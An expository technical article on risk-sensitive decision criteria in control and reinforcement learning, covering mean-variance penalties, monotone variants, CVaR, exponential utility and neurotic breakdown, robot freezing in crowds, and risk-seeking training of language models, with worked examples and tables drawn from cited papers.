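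Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the method at lunchtime in a university cafeteria. They completed 488 runs, in which a robot about the size of a human torso had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. An operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

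| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of cooperation | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperation, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Cooperation, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report the unadjusted figures and conclude that modelling cooperation makes the robot up to 3.3 times as safe. But the planner without cooperation happened to face denser crowds. The last column applies each planner's failure rate at each level of crowding to the crowds that the first planner faced. After this adjustment, the best planner is about twice as safe. That is still a large improvement, although the estimate is based on very few runs in the densest crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all three planners usually failed.

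The planner without cooperation tried to keep clear of people by creeping along the walls, but its steering wasn't precise enough for that. It rarely failed by standing still. A fourth planner is more like the cautious controller. It drove straight towards its goal at the highest speed that kept the predicted risk of collision acceptable, and in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre that speed was zero. It was never unsafe, so a score that counted only safety would rank it level with the human operators who steered the robot by remote control in other runs, even though they got the robot through crowds in which this planner would have stood still until the crowd thinned.

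Standing still also makes it harder for people to cooperate with the robot. Trautman and colleagues observe that someone who meets a motionless robot can't tell whether it is waiting or switched off. With their cooperative planner, the robot kept turning on the spot to look for a way through, which showed people that it was trying to move. Once, a diner kept stepping round to stay in front of it, in what the researchers call the "robot dance".

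Counting on people to make way is also risky because some won't, and Trautman and colleagues concede that their forecasts presumably don't describe people correctly. *Frozone* (2020) doesn't assume that people will make way. It identifies the pedestrians who are likely to hem the robot in, works out the zone where that would happen, and steers the robot away before it gets there. The method is meant to make freezing less common for robots with limited sensors in crowds of up to about one person per square metre. According to *Frozone*, freezing is hard to rule out altogether beyond a certain density unless people cooperate.

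## Can a variance penalty make an agent turn down reward?

An agent whose score includes a penalty for variance may refuse to act even when it knows the exact odds and has nothing to lose. Cautious controllers and frozen robots, by contrast, hold back because they can't predict well enough what will happen if they act.

The standard setting for this problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and these determine the probabilities of the reward and of the next state. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The mean-variance criterion, which Harry Markowitz introduced to finance in 1952, scores a policy by

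score = E[W] − λ Var(W)

where W is the total reward and λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose inaction always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. Acting can never turn out worse than inaction. Its reward has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 5 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5. Inaction scores 0, so the agent does nothing.

A criterion is monotone if it never ranks one option below another when the first does at least as well in every case. The example shows that the mean-variance criterion is not monotone. Even someone who dreads losses would accept a free lottery ticket, so the agent's refusal is not ordinary risk aversion. The agent would accept the ticket in the example if the prize were smaller.

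| Prize (50% chance, otherwise 0) | Mean | Variance | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | −7.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | −1,200 |

With a smaller penalty, an agent still turns down free gambles if the prizes are large enough. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026), a study of how market makers should set prices, proves that the criterion is not monotone from the fact that a gain with a mean of 1 can have an arbitrarily large variance. For example, a ticket that wins N with probability 1/N has a mean of 1 and a variance of N − 1. With λ = 0.001, an agent would refuse a free ticket with a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning 2,000.

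### The target hidden in the score

The score contains a target that nobody chose. As with the thermostats, the average of (W − y)² is the variance plus a squared bias, which is zero when y is the mean. The mean-variance score is therefore the largest value, over all y, of the average of W − λ(W − y)². Completing the square gives

W − λ(W − y)² = y + 1/(4λ) − λ(W − t)², where t = y + 1/(2λ)

For the best policy, y is its mean reward. The agent therefore behaves as if its target were 1/(2λ) above its own average reward, and any reward beyond that target counts as error. In the example, inaction has a mean of 0, so the target is 1. Inaction misses the target by 1, while acting misses it by 1 or 9.

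Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, base an algorithm on the same idea. It starts with a guess for y, finds the best policy for that guess, replaces y with the policy's mean, and repeats. For a fixed y the problem is an ordinary one, provided the agent keeps track of the reward it has collected so far. With an exponential utility it would not need this running total. The algorithm always found the best policy in their portfolio and queueing examples, but in an inventory problem it found policies that were only locally best.

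### Why several steps make it harder

Variance had been causing trouble in Markov decision processes for decades. The usual way to solve one is to work backwards from the last step, because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. With variance it does. If X is what happens early on, then

Var(W) = E[Var(W|X)] + Var(E[W|X])

Making the rest of the process more predictable after every X lowers only the first term. The second term can rise, as it did when steering the ferry on clear days made its landing place less predictable overall.

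Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, explained that this rules out policy iteration, the standard method of improving a policy state by state. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, subtracted a penalty for the variability of rewards and wrote the problem in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state. That version is non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a policy that is better than similar policies but isn't the best overall.

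An agent can turn down reward even when the reward for each available action is certain. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each step is equally likely to be poor or rich, whatever the agent does. The agent can take 2 or 4 in a poor step, and 8 or 10 in a rich one. Always taking the larger amount gives a mean of 7 per step and a variance of 9. Taking 4 in poor steps and 8 in rich ones gives a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. If the penalty weight λ is above 0.2, the second policy scores higher, so the agent takes 8 in rich steps when it could take 10.

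In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) showed that the best policy may need memory. In one of their examples, an agent can decline to play and get 0, or play a round that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. If it plays, it can then collect a guaranteed reward of 1. Suppose the total must have no variance. An agent that remembers the result of the round can collect the second reward only if the round paid 0, so its total is always 1. An agent that doesn't remember the result can't do this, so it has to decline to play.

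The agent with a memory does better than the one without, but it turns down a guaranteed reward after a lucky start. Always collecting the second reward would give a total of 1 or 2, never less than 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may even seek losses later to keep the variance small.

Acting at random can help when the variance has a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and an agent can choose between a certain 0 and an action whose reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Always taking the action exceeds the limit. Taking it with probability p gives a variance of 2p − p², which is within the limit for p up to about 0.29, so the agent can earn 0.29 on average instead of nothing. Randomness doesn't help when the objective penalizes variance instead of limiting it. The variance of a mixture is at least the average variance of its parts,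 so a random mixture of two policies never scores higher than the better of them. Xia and Yu prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal for their penalized problem, though it may depend on the history.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Their proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose a fair coin either ends the process with a total of 0 or sends the agent through the list, where it must add or subtract each number. The total has zero variance only if the additions and subtractions cancel, so finding a zero-variance policy means splitting the list. An agent maximizing expected reward would instead add every number. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms that are practical when the rewards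 are small whole numbers.

### Plans that the agent will want to abandon

The game with the optional second reward also shows that mean-variance plans can be time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan at the start may not be the best one later. Suppose λ = 3. Always collecting the second reward scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while collecting it only after an unlucky round scores 1, so the agent plans to turn the reward down if the round goes well. But once the round is over, its result no longer adds any variance, and collecting a guaranteed 1 scores higher than refusing it.

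An agent that can commit to its original plan will stick to it. If it can't, it may instead predict what it will do later and choose its first action accordingly. Economists call this consistent planning.

| λ | Total reward if the agent can bind itself | Total reward under consistent planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | always 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 8 | always 1 | always 0 |

With λ = 3, the agent that can't bind itself earns more than the one that can. With λ = 8, it foresees that it will always collect the second reward, and the resulting variance gives playing a score of −0.5. It therefore declines to play, choosing a guaranteed 0 over a total of at least 1. Consistent planning stops the agent from abandoning its plans, but it doesn't make the criterion monotone.

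Investors face the same problem on a larger scale. In the market studied in *Better Than Pre-committed Optimal Mean-Variance Policy in a Jump Diffusion Market*, by Cui, Li and Shi, the best initial plan is to hold risky assets in proportion to how far current wealth falls below a target, which is the target implicit in the score, discounted for interest. If a sudden jump in prices takes wealth above the target, the holding becomes negative. If the market has only one stock, the investor would then bet against it even though it should outperform the bank account.

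*Better than dynamic mean-variance* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2012) shows that such an investor can do better by withdrawing money. The revised plan gives the same mean and variance of final wealth as the original, and the investor also keeps the withdrawals. *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (Černý, 2019) proves that wherever withdrawing money leaves the score no worse, some plan with withdrawals makes it strictly better.

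Černý also argues that the link between these withdrawals and time inconsistency is accidental. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) supports this with a one-period example. Investment A pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal chance, and B pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. B is never worse, yet its Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is 0.802 against 0.811 for A. An investor who holds B and gives away 0.9 whenever it pays 2.4 raises the ratio to 0.816. Time inconsistency can't explain this because the example has no later decisions, so the fault must lie in how the ratio treats large gains.

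This fault does no harm in some markets. In Cui, Li and Shi's model, wealth never exceeds the target if prices never jump. *Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Semimartingale Markets* (2024) proves that in a complete market, where investors can construct any payoff from the available assets, the best mean-variance plan is also the best under a monotone version of the criterion.

### Minimizing variance whatever the mean

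Some researchers go further and defend ignoring the mean altogether. Xia's 2014 conference paper, *An Iterative Approach to Reduce the Variance of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, describes minimizing variance "regardless of the mean performance" as meaningful in both theory and practice. Its main example is a process plant that needs steady reactions to keep product quality consistent.

The paper tests its algorithm on a process with three states, which have rewards of 10, 1 and 2. Each state has three possible actions, so there are 27 policies. The algorithm ends at the policy with the least variance when it starts from any of 24 of these. That policy has a variance of 0.83 and a mean reward of 1.99. When the algorithm starts from one of the other three, it ends at a policy with a variance of 13.1 and a mean reward of 8. Solving for how often each state occurs shows that, under the lower-variance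 policy, the process spends 89% of its time in the state with a reward of 2 and only 1% in the state with a reward of 10.

Xia correctly counts the steadier policy as the global optimum by this measure. But the example doesn't fit the defence very well. The paper mill's engineers could move the average separately by changing the set point. In the three-state process, no action adds a constant to every reward, so the agent has to give up three quarters of its average reward to become steady. Adding the mean to the score doesn't necessarily help, since with λ = 0.5 the steadier policy still scores slightly higher (1.57 against 1.45).

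The defence is much stronger when every available policy has the same mean, because minimizing variance then can't lower the mean. Xia shows that the algorithm always finds the best policy in that case. Six years later, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, Xia (2020) wrote that it is important in real life to consider mean and variance together, and applied the combined score to smoothing the output of a wind farm with energy storage.

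### Penalizing each step instead of the total

One popular repair is to penalize the variance of the reward at each step. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by estimating the average reward y and then training an ordinary agent on the modified reward

r − λr² + 2λry

The method repeats these two steps as training continues, so it can use standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms such as TD3. In tests on simulated robots, earlier methods that penalized the variance of total reward learned almost nothing, with one exception. But the modified reward still peaks when a step's reward is 1/(2λ) above the average. With λ = 1, as in the main tests, increasing a step's reward beyond 0.5 above average lowers the modified reward.

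Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions and compared their method with plain TD3, averaging over ten training runs.

| Task | Change in mean total reward | Change in variance of total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% |
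| Reacher | −1% | 0% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% |

On Hopper, Swimmer and the double pendulum, the robots became much more consistent and lost almost no reward. On HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, they lost about half their reward. Zhang and colleagues still count these three among the six tasks on which their method beat TD3, because they compare mean minus variance. That comparison depends heavily on the units of reward. When λ = 1, a standard deviation of 100 subtracts 10,000 points, which can easily be more than the entire mean. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a designer who changes the units has to change λ as well.

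Penalizing per-step variance can also make an agent prefer inaction to certain success. Suppose an agent can repeat a 100-step job that always ends with a reward of 100. Doing the job gives a per-step reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so for any λ above about 0.01 the agent scores higher by never finishing a job. Penalizing the variance of the total reward would not have this effect, because the total is certain.

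*Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) explains when each kind of variance matters. A video stream that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between averages 2 megabits per second in every viewing, but the picture may stutter. Variation within a run matters here, whereas a worker paid once a month may not mind it. Brázdil and colleagues also found that requiring zero variance is computationally easy when the agent cares about its long-run average reward, whereas the problem for total reward is NP-hard.

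Vadori and colleagues propose penalizing only surprises, meaning differences between each reward and the reward the agent expected when it chose its action. Their agent takes the 10 instead of the 8 because it knows both amounts in advance. When the penalty was raised in a portfolio test, an ordinary mean-variance agent invested less in both the risky asset and the risk-free one, which makes little sense. Their agent reduced its investment only in the risky asset. A large enough penalty still makes their agent refuse the free gamble of 0 or 10, because it can't know the payoff in advance.

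### Changing how the score treats large gains

Other repairs change how the score treats unusually good results. The table shows how some of them score the free gamble, with a penalty of 0.5 for any criterion that includes one. Inaction scores 0 under all four criteria.

| Criterion | Score for 0 or 10 | Score for 0 or 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | −7.5 | −124,500 |
| Mean-semivariance | −1.25 | −62,000 |
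| Monotone mean-variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 0 | 0 |

Semivariance, which Markowitz proposed in 1959, counts only the squared shortfalls below the mean. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mean-Semivariance Policy Optimization via Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy with rewards of 1, 1 and −2 to one with rewards of −1, −1 and 2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, but the first has a semivariance of 4/3 and the second 2/3, so minimizing semivariance correctly favours the policy with the large gain.

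But an agent penalized for semivariance can still turn down the free gamble. A larger prize raises the mean, so a payoff of 0 counts as a larger shortfall. Measuring shortfalls from a fixed level instead of the mean would solve this, because the shortfall at 0 would no longer grow with the prize. Ma and colleagues also point out that semivariance, like variance, is time-inconsistent. They mention taking its square root, which can make the criterion monotone if the penalty isn't too large, but leave this for future work because the square root makes learning from data harder.

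Maccheroni and colleagues repaired the criterion more directly. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences*, constructed the monotone criterion that best approximates the mean-variance one and agrees with it wherever the original is already monotone. One way to calculate it is to let the agent throw away any part of each payoff before scoring what is left:

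monotone score = the highest value of E[W − Y] − ½Var(W − Y), over all Y ≥ 0

The free gamble scores highest if the agent throws away everything above 2, which leaves a gamble of 0 or 2 with a score of 0.5. The agent doesn't have to actually discard the money, so it accepts the gamble and keeps the full 10 if it wins.

Another formula for the same score shows what was wrong with the original. It lets an adversary replace the true probabilities p with others, q, and takes the lowest value of

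E_q[W] + ½(E_p[(q/p)²] − 1)

where the second term charges the adversary for departing from the truth. In the free gamble, the adversary does best by giving the prize a probability of 0, and the score is again 0.5. If q could be negative, the formula would give the ordinary mean-variance score instead. The adversary would give the prize a "probability" of −2, and the result would be −20 + 12.5 = −7.5. With a negative weight on winning, a larger prize lowers the score.

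Under the monotone criterion, a larger prize never lowers the score, but it may not raise it. In the free gamble, prizes of 2, 10 and 1,000 all score 0.5. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) describes a further modification by Wang and colleagues that makes the criterion strictly monotone, so that more is always better. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Černý and colleagues work out the best investment plans under the original monotone criterion when returns are independent over time. They make the problem time-consistent by fixing one number at the start. The investor then takes less risk as wealth approaches a ceiling and none once wealth has passed it. This is much better than betting on losses, but the investor still has no reason to seek further gains above the ceiling.

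Conditional value at risk is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, and does not use variance. It is monotone, but half of the free gamble's results are 0, so the average of the worst 10% is 0 however large the prize is. The agent is therefore indifferent between accepting and refusing the gamble.

This indifference can prevent an agent from learning. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard training methods for conditional value at risk can ignore successful runs, a problem they call "blindness to success". Suppose an untrained agent reaches its goal in 1% of runs and gets a reward of 0 in the rest. The worst 5% of runs all have a reward of 0, so if the agent learns only from those, training discards the few successes it could have learned from.

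Greenberg and colleagues avoid this by training on all runs first, then gradually narrowing to the worst ones, while giving the agent more practice in difficult conditions. The method worked on maze, driving and resource-allocation tasks, including some where standard training failed completely. It helps the agent find good policies but doesn't change how those policies are finally scored. If failure gives a reward of 0, a policy that succeeds in 90% of runs and a policy that never tries both average 0 over their worst 5% of runs.

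## Do exponential risk-sensitive costs avoid the problem?

An agent with an exponential risk-sensitive objective accepts every gamble that can win but cannot lose, while an agent with a variance penalty may refuse some of them. But if the exponential agent is risk-averse enough, it can still prefer doing nothing to an excellent bet, because a small chance of a small loss then outweighs a prize of any size.

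The exponential criterion for a total reward R is

score = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θR)]

where θ > 0 sets how averse the agent is to risk. The score is a certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed reward that the agent would value as much as the gamble. As θ approaches zero, the score approaches the expected reward. A controller that faces a cost C minimizes the mirror image, (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)]. Many papers call this the entropic risk measure.

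Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) introduced the exponential criterion to Markov decision processes. Jacobson applied it to linear control in 1973. Whittle's *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981) extended Jacobson's work to controllers that have to estimate the state.

With θ = 1, the free gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance scores just under ln 2, or about 0.69, because the average of exp(−R) is barely above one half. Inaction scores 0, so the agent accepts the gamble. This holds for free gambles in general because the criterion is monotone. If one option pays at least as much as another in every case, its exp(−θR) is never larger, so its average is no larger and its score is at least as high. Raising the prize above 10 always increases the score, but only slightly, because this gamble's score stays below ln 2 however large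 the prize is.

### What the variance formula leaves out

For small θ, the exponential criterion is almost the same as the mean-variance one. The quantity ln E[exp(−θR)] is the cumulant-generating function at −θ. Its first two derivatives at zero are the mean μ and the variance, so it is roughly −θμ + ½θ²Var(R). Dividing by −θ gives

score ≈ μ − (θ/2) Var(R)

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, give the terms that this approximation omits. The first is (θ²/6)κ₃, where κ₃ measures skew and is positive when the distribution has a long tail of gains. It raises the agent's score for large gains, which variance counts only as spread. Here are the approximate and exact scores for the free gamble.

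| θ | Mean minus θ/2 times variance | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 1.37 |
| 1 | −7.50 | 0.69 |

Adding a few more terms does not help when θ = 1. The next two nonzero terms change the estimate from −7.5 to about 45 and then to about −303, because the series for this gamble converges only when θ is below 0.31. As a rule of thumb, Jonnalagadda and colleagues keep θ no larger than the mean divided by the variance, which is 0.2 here. The rule doesn't guarantee that the variance term dominates, so they then check the size of the next two terms.

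If R is Gaussian, every term after the variance is zero, so the two criteria agree exactly. A Gaussian reward always has some chance of being negative, so it can't be the kind of free gamble on which the criteria disagree.

The exponential also removes the time inconsistency of mean-variance plans. If the agent has already earned W and will earn a further R, then exp(−θ(W + R)) = exp(−θW) exp(−θR). The first factor is the same for every option, so past rewards don't affect the best choice. An agent offered a guaranteed extra reward therefore takes it, however lucky it has been so far. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) reports that no other non-linear criterion of this kind lets an agent plan backwards one state at a time.

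With discounting, a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much, so the agent's effective risk aversion at that step is θγᵗ, and it should take more risks as time passes. The best policy may then depend on the time as well as the state, as *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) points out.

### When a small loss outweighs any prize

Suppose acting loses 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise wins 10, for a mean of 9.45. Its exponential risk-sensitive score is about 2.0 at θ = 1 but −0.4 at θ = 5, so the more risk-averse agent does nothing, which scores 0.

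A larger prize would not change its mind. A large win adds almost nothing to the average of exp(−θR), so the loss determines the score. If an agent loses L with probability p, it refuses the gamble whatever the prize once p exp(θL) reaches 1, or

θ ≥ ln(1/p) / L

For this gamble, the limit is about 3. At θ = 5, an agent would turn down a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3, even if it would otherwise win a very large amount.

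This passivity is more reasonable than refusing a free lottery ticket, because doing nothing protects the agent from a loss. Whether the protection is worth 9.45 depends on whether somebody chose θ sensibly, which is hard. Like the weight on a variance penalty, θ has to change with the units of reward. An agent with θ = 1 accepts the gamble when reward is measured in dollars but refuses the same gamble when it is measured in cents.

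In the town whose crew cleans the streets on 80% of days, the department would send the crew at any θ if the crew were free. If clean streets are worth 1, the most the department would pay for the crew falls from 0.80 when it is indifferent to risk to 0.70 at θ = 1 and 0.16 at θ = 10. As θ rises, the department becomes less willing to risk paying for nothing, so it leaves the crew idle at lower and lower prices.

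Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prefer a related measure, entropic value at risk, which doesn't depend on units. The designer picks a level α between 0 and 1, and the measure is the highest value, over all θ, of the exponential score plus (ln α)/θ. In their version of gambler's ruin, where a gambler can keep betting or quit, the gambler with α = 0.2 always quits. The free gamble also has a value of 0 under this measure for any α up to one half, so the agent is again indifferent between accepting it and doing nothing.

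### How a linear controller breaks down

In the classic linear-quadratic problem, the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. In a one-step version, the state starts at x, the controller adds u, and then noise with variance σ² is added. The next state is therefore normally distributed with mean m = x + u and variance σ². The cost is half of u² plus half the square of the next state.

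To score an action, the controller has to average exp(θz²/2) over the next state z. The normal density contributes a factor of exp(−(z − m)²/(2σ²)), so the coefficient of z² in the combined exponent is

½(θ − 1/σ²)

If θσ² is below 1, this is negative and the average is finite. The state's contribution to the risk-sensitive cost is then

m² / (2(1 − θσ²)) − ln(1 − θσ²) / (2θ)

and the best action is u = −x / (2 − θσ²). Once θσ² reaches 1, the exponent no longer falls as z grows, and the average is infinite whatever m is. Every action then has an infinite cost and ties with doing nothing. Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, calls this neurotic breakdown, a name that goes back to Whittle.

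The table shows the case where x = 10 and σ² = 1. Negative θ means that the controller seeks risk.

| θ | Best action | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −0.9 | 42.2 | 9.1 |
| −1 | −3.3 | 28.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 | −5.0 | 25.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | −6.7 | 28.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | −9.1 | 42.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 or more | All tie | n/a | n/a |

As θ rises, the controller acts more and more strongly until every action suddenly scores the same. A cautious controller acts less when the gain is uncertain, but here the noise is added to the state, so a more risk-averse controller pushes the state harder towards zero. A risk-seeking controller does almost nothing, because it behaves as if the noise will bring the state back without any control effort.

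With more steps, breakdown occurs if the same kind of condition fails at any of them. In an example from Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, reducing variability raises the average cost more steeply as θ grows. Increasing θ from 0 to 1.25 raises the average cost by 4.5% and lowers its standard deviation by 8%. Increasing θ to 2 raises the average cost by another 15% but lowers the standard deviation by only 2%. Simulations in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) follow the same pattern, with tighter control and more effort as θ approaches breakdown. That paper's alternative, which constrains the risk instead of using an exponential, worked at every setting.

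This breakdown can happen only if costs can grow without limit. If costs are capped, the score stays finite for every θ but approaches the worst possible cost as θ grows. Suppose every policy has some chance of the same disaster. Cutting that chance from 10% to 0.1% improves the score by at most about (ln 100)/θ, or 0.05 when θ is 100. Under extreme risk aversion, the score therefore depends on whether a disaster is possible but hardly at all on how likely it is.

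### The link to worst-case control

Like the monotone mean-variance score, the exponential score is what remains after an adversary has changed the probabilities from p to q. It is the lowest value, over all q, of

E_q[R] + (1/θ) D(q‖p)

where D is the divergence of q from p, now in natural logarithms. In the free gamble, the adversary does best by giving the prize almost no chance, for which it pays about (ln 2)/θ. A larger θ makes such changes cheaper. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* explains that an agent that distrusts its model and one that dislikes risk can therefore follow the same decision rules. This is a good argument for using the criterion when nobody is sure of the probabilities.

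In the linear-quadratic problem, the adversary can simply choose the noise w. Jacobson had already related the exponential criterion to games of this kind in 1973. For the single step above, the controller picks u to minimize the highest value, over all w, of

½u² + ½(x + u + w)² − w² / (2θσ²)

The last term penalizes the adversary for implausibly large noise. H-infinity control is a worst-case method that uses no probabilities. The designer chooses a limit g on amplification and looks for a controller that keeps the total squared output below g² times the total squared disturbance, for every disturbance, when the system starts at rest. This problem coincides with the adversarial one when g² = 1/(θσ²).

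This explains the breakdown at θσ² = 1. The controller can't predict the latest disturbance, which goes straight into the next state, so no controller can guarantee an amplification below 1. Setting θσ² above 1 requires that guarantee. An H-infinity control engineer would conclude that the limit can't be met and relax it, but a program that only compares scores would count idling as one of the best available policies.

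### What risk-averse agents have learned

Most papers on reinforcement learning use a parameter β equal to −θ, but the values here are all for θ.

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) tested agents on a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Falling off the cliff carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. Risk-averse agents took longer routes away from the cliff, while risk-seeking ones walked along its edge. At θ = 10, the agent never reached its goal. Granados and Pacheco attribute this failure to numerical instability, because the values the agent had to estimate exploded.

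That is plausible, but the rewards could also explain the result. With a discount factor of 0.85, the total penalty for wandering forever is at most 6.7, less than the penalty for a fall. If every route to the goal carries some risk of falling, a sufficiently risk-averse agent would rather wander.

Their main contribution is a way to learn the logarithm of the exponential values while limiting the size of each update. In a pole-balancing task, learning the exponential values directly found the best policy at only one of four settings of θ, while the new method found it at all four. They also tested three simulated robots that could run in either direction, with random noise added to the reward on one side. Over ten runs, the risk-averse robots mostly avoided the noisy side and earned about as much reward as those trained with Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance method, and the Ant robot earned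 more. These tests provide little evidence about passivity, because a robot could avoid the noise without giving up reward by running the other way.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues compared risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions of one algorithm. On a cliff task with deterministic movement, the average route was 17.0 steps for the risk-averse version (θ = 0.01), 15.5 for the neutral one (θ = 0) and 15.0 for the risk-seeking one (θ = −0.01). In a diabetes simulation where the agent saw only the patient's current blood glucose, the risk-averse agent kept an adult patient's glucose stable, while a risk-neutral agent trained with a different algorithm gave a fatal overdose of insulin. Keeping glucose stable was useful because the reward already specified a healthy range.

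They also trained agents to invest in ten large US companies and the rest of the market, using data from 2013 to 2019. The table shows results for 2021 to 2023, with the Sharpe ratio calculated with a risk-free rate of zero.

| θ | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +46% | −0.86 |
| 0.05 | +24% | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | +22% | 0.06 |
| 0 | −90% | −0.68 |
| −0.01 | −85% | −1.48 |
| −0.05 | −75% | −1.20 |
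| −0.10 | −50% | −0.64 |

Every averse agent made money and every other agent lost at least half, but this is weaker evidence for risk aversion than it seems. The first two rows are inconsistent if their returns and Sharpe ratios come from the same data, because a positive compounded return requires a positive average return and therefore a positive Sharpe ratio. The neutral agent's 90% loss is also more a sign that its training failed to carry over to new data than a sign of what maximizing expected return would achieve.

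Stronger risk preferences also slow learning. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves that, for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with |θ|/(1 − γ), and that no algorithm can avoid this. This happens because a rare outcome can dominate the average of an exponential, so an agent that hasn't seen that outcome yet may estimate the average badly.

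### Seeking risk on purpose

Some recent work on language models makes θ negative, because ordinary training tends to settle on a few familiar solutions. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first tests this on a choice among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The agent initially strongly favoured an action worth 0.6, though the best was worth 1. Its reward stayed near 0.6 when θ was between 0 and −4. It found the best action when θ was −4 or below, but took longer when θ was very negative.

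They then trained language models on mathematics problems, scoring each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If only one of 16 attempts at a problem is correct, setting θ = −2 more than doubles the weight training gives to that success. The results for two of the models, averaged over six benchmarks, were as follows.

| Model and training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
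|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, standard | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, risk-seeking | 21.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 27.7% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, risk-seeking | 30.3% | 53.1% |

For a single problem with rewards of 0 and 1, every θ ranks policies by their chance of success. In the first test, the same action is best for every θ. The gains therefore seem to come from learning that puts more weight on hard problems and rare successes, rather than from a preference for unpredictable results.

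The case for seeking risk is more direct when only the best attempt matters. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one research problem at a time, with 512 attempts at each of 50 steps. They point out that a policy can have a very low average reward and still succeed if it sets a new record once. For one graphics-processor task, their method produced code that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It also slightly improved the best known bound for a problem posed by Erdős.

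The method's developers found it hard to choose one θ for every task, because a very negative value made early training unstable and a mild one stopped distinguishing between attempts later on, so the method adjusts θ for each batch. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives the rule, which sets θ so that the exponential weights diverge from equal weights by exactly ln 2, the same divergence as ignoring half the attempts and weighting the rest equally. The method also has a search rule that returns to promising earlier solutions, so its record results don't measure the effect of the exponential objective alone.

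## What do agents trained to minimize surprise learn to do?

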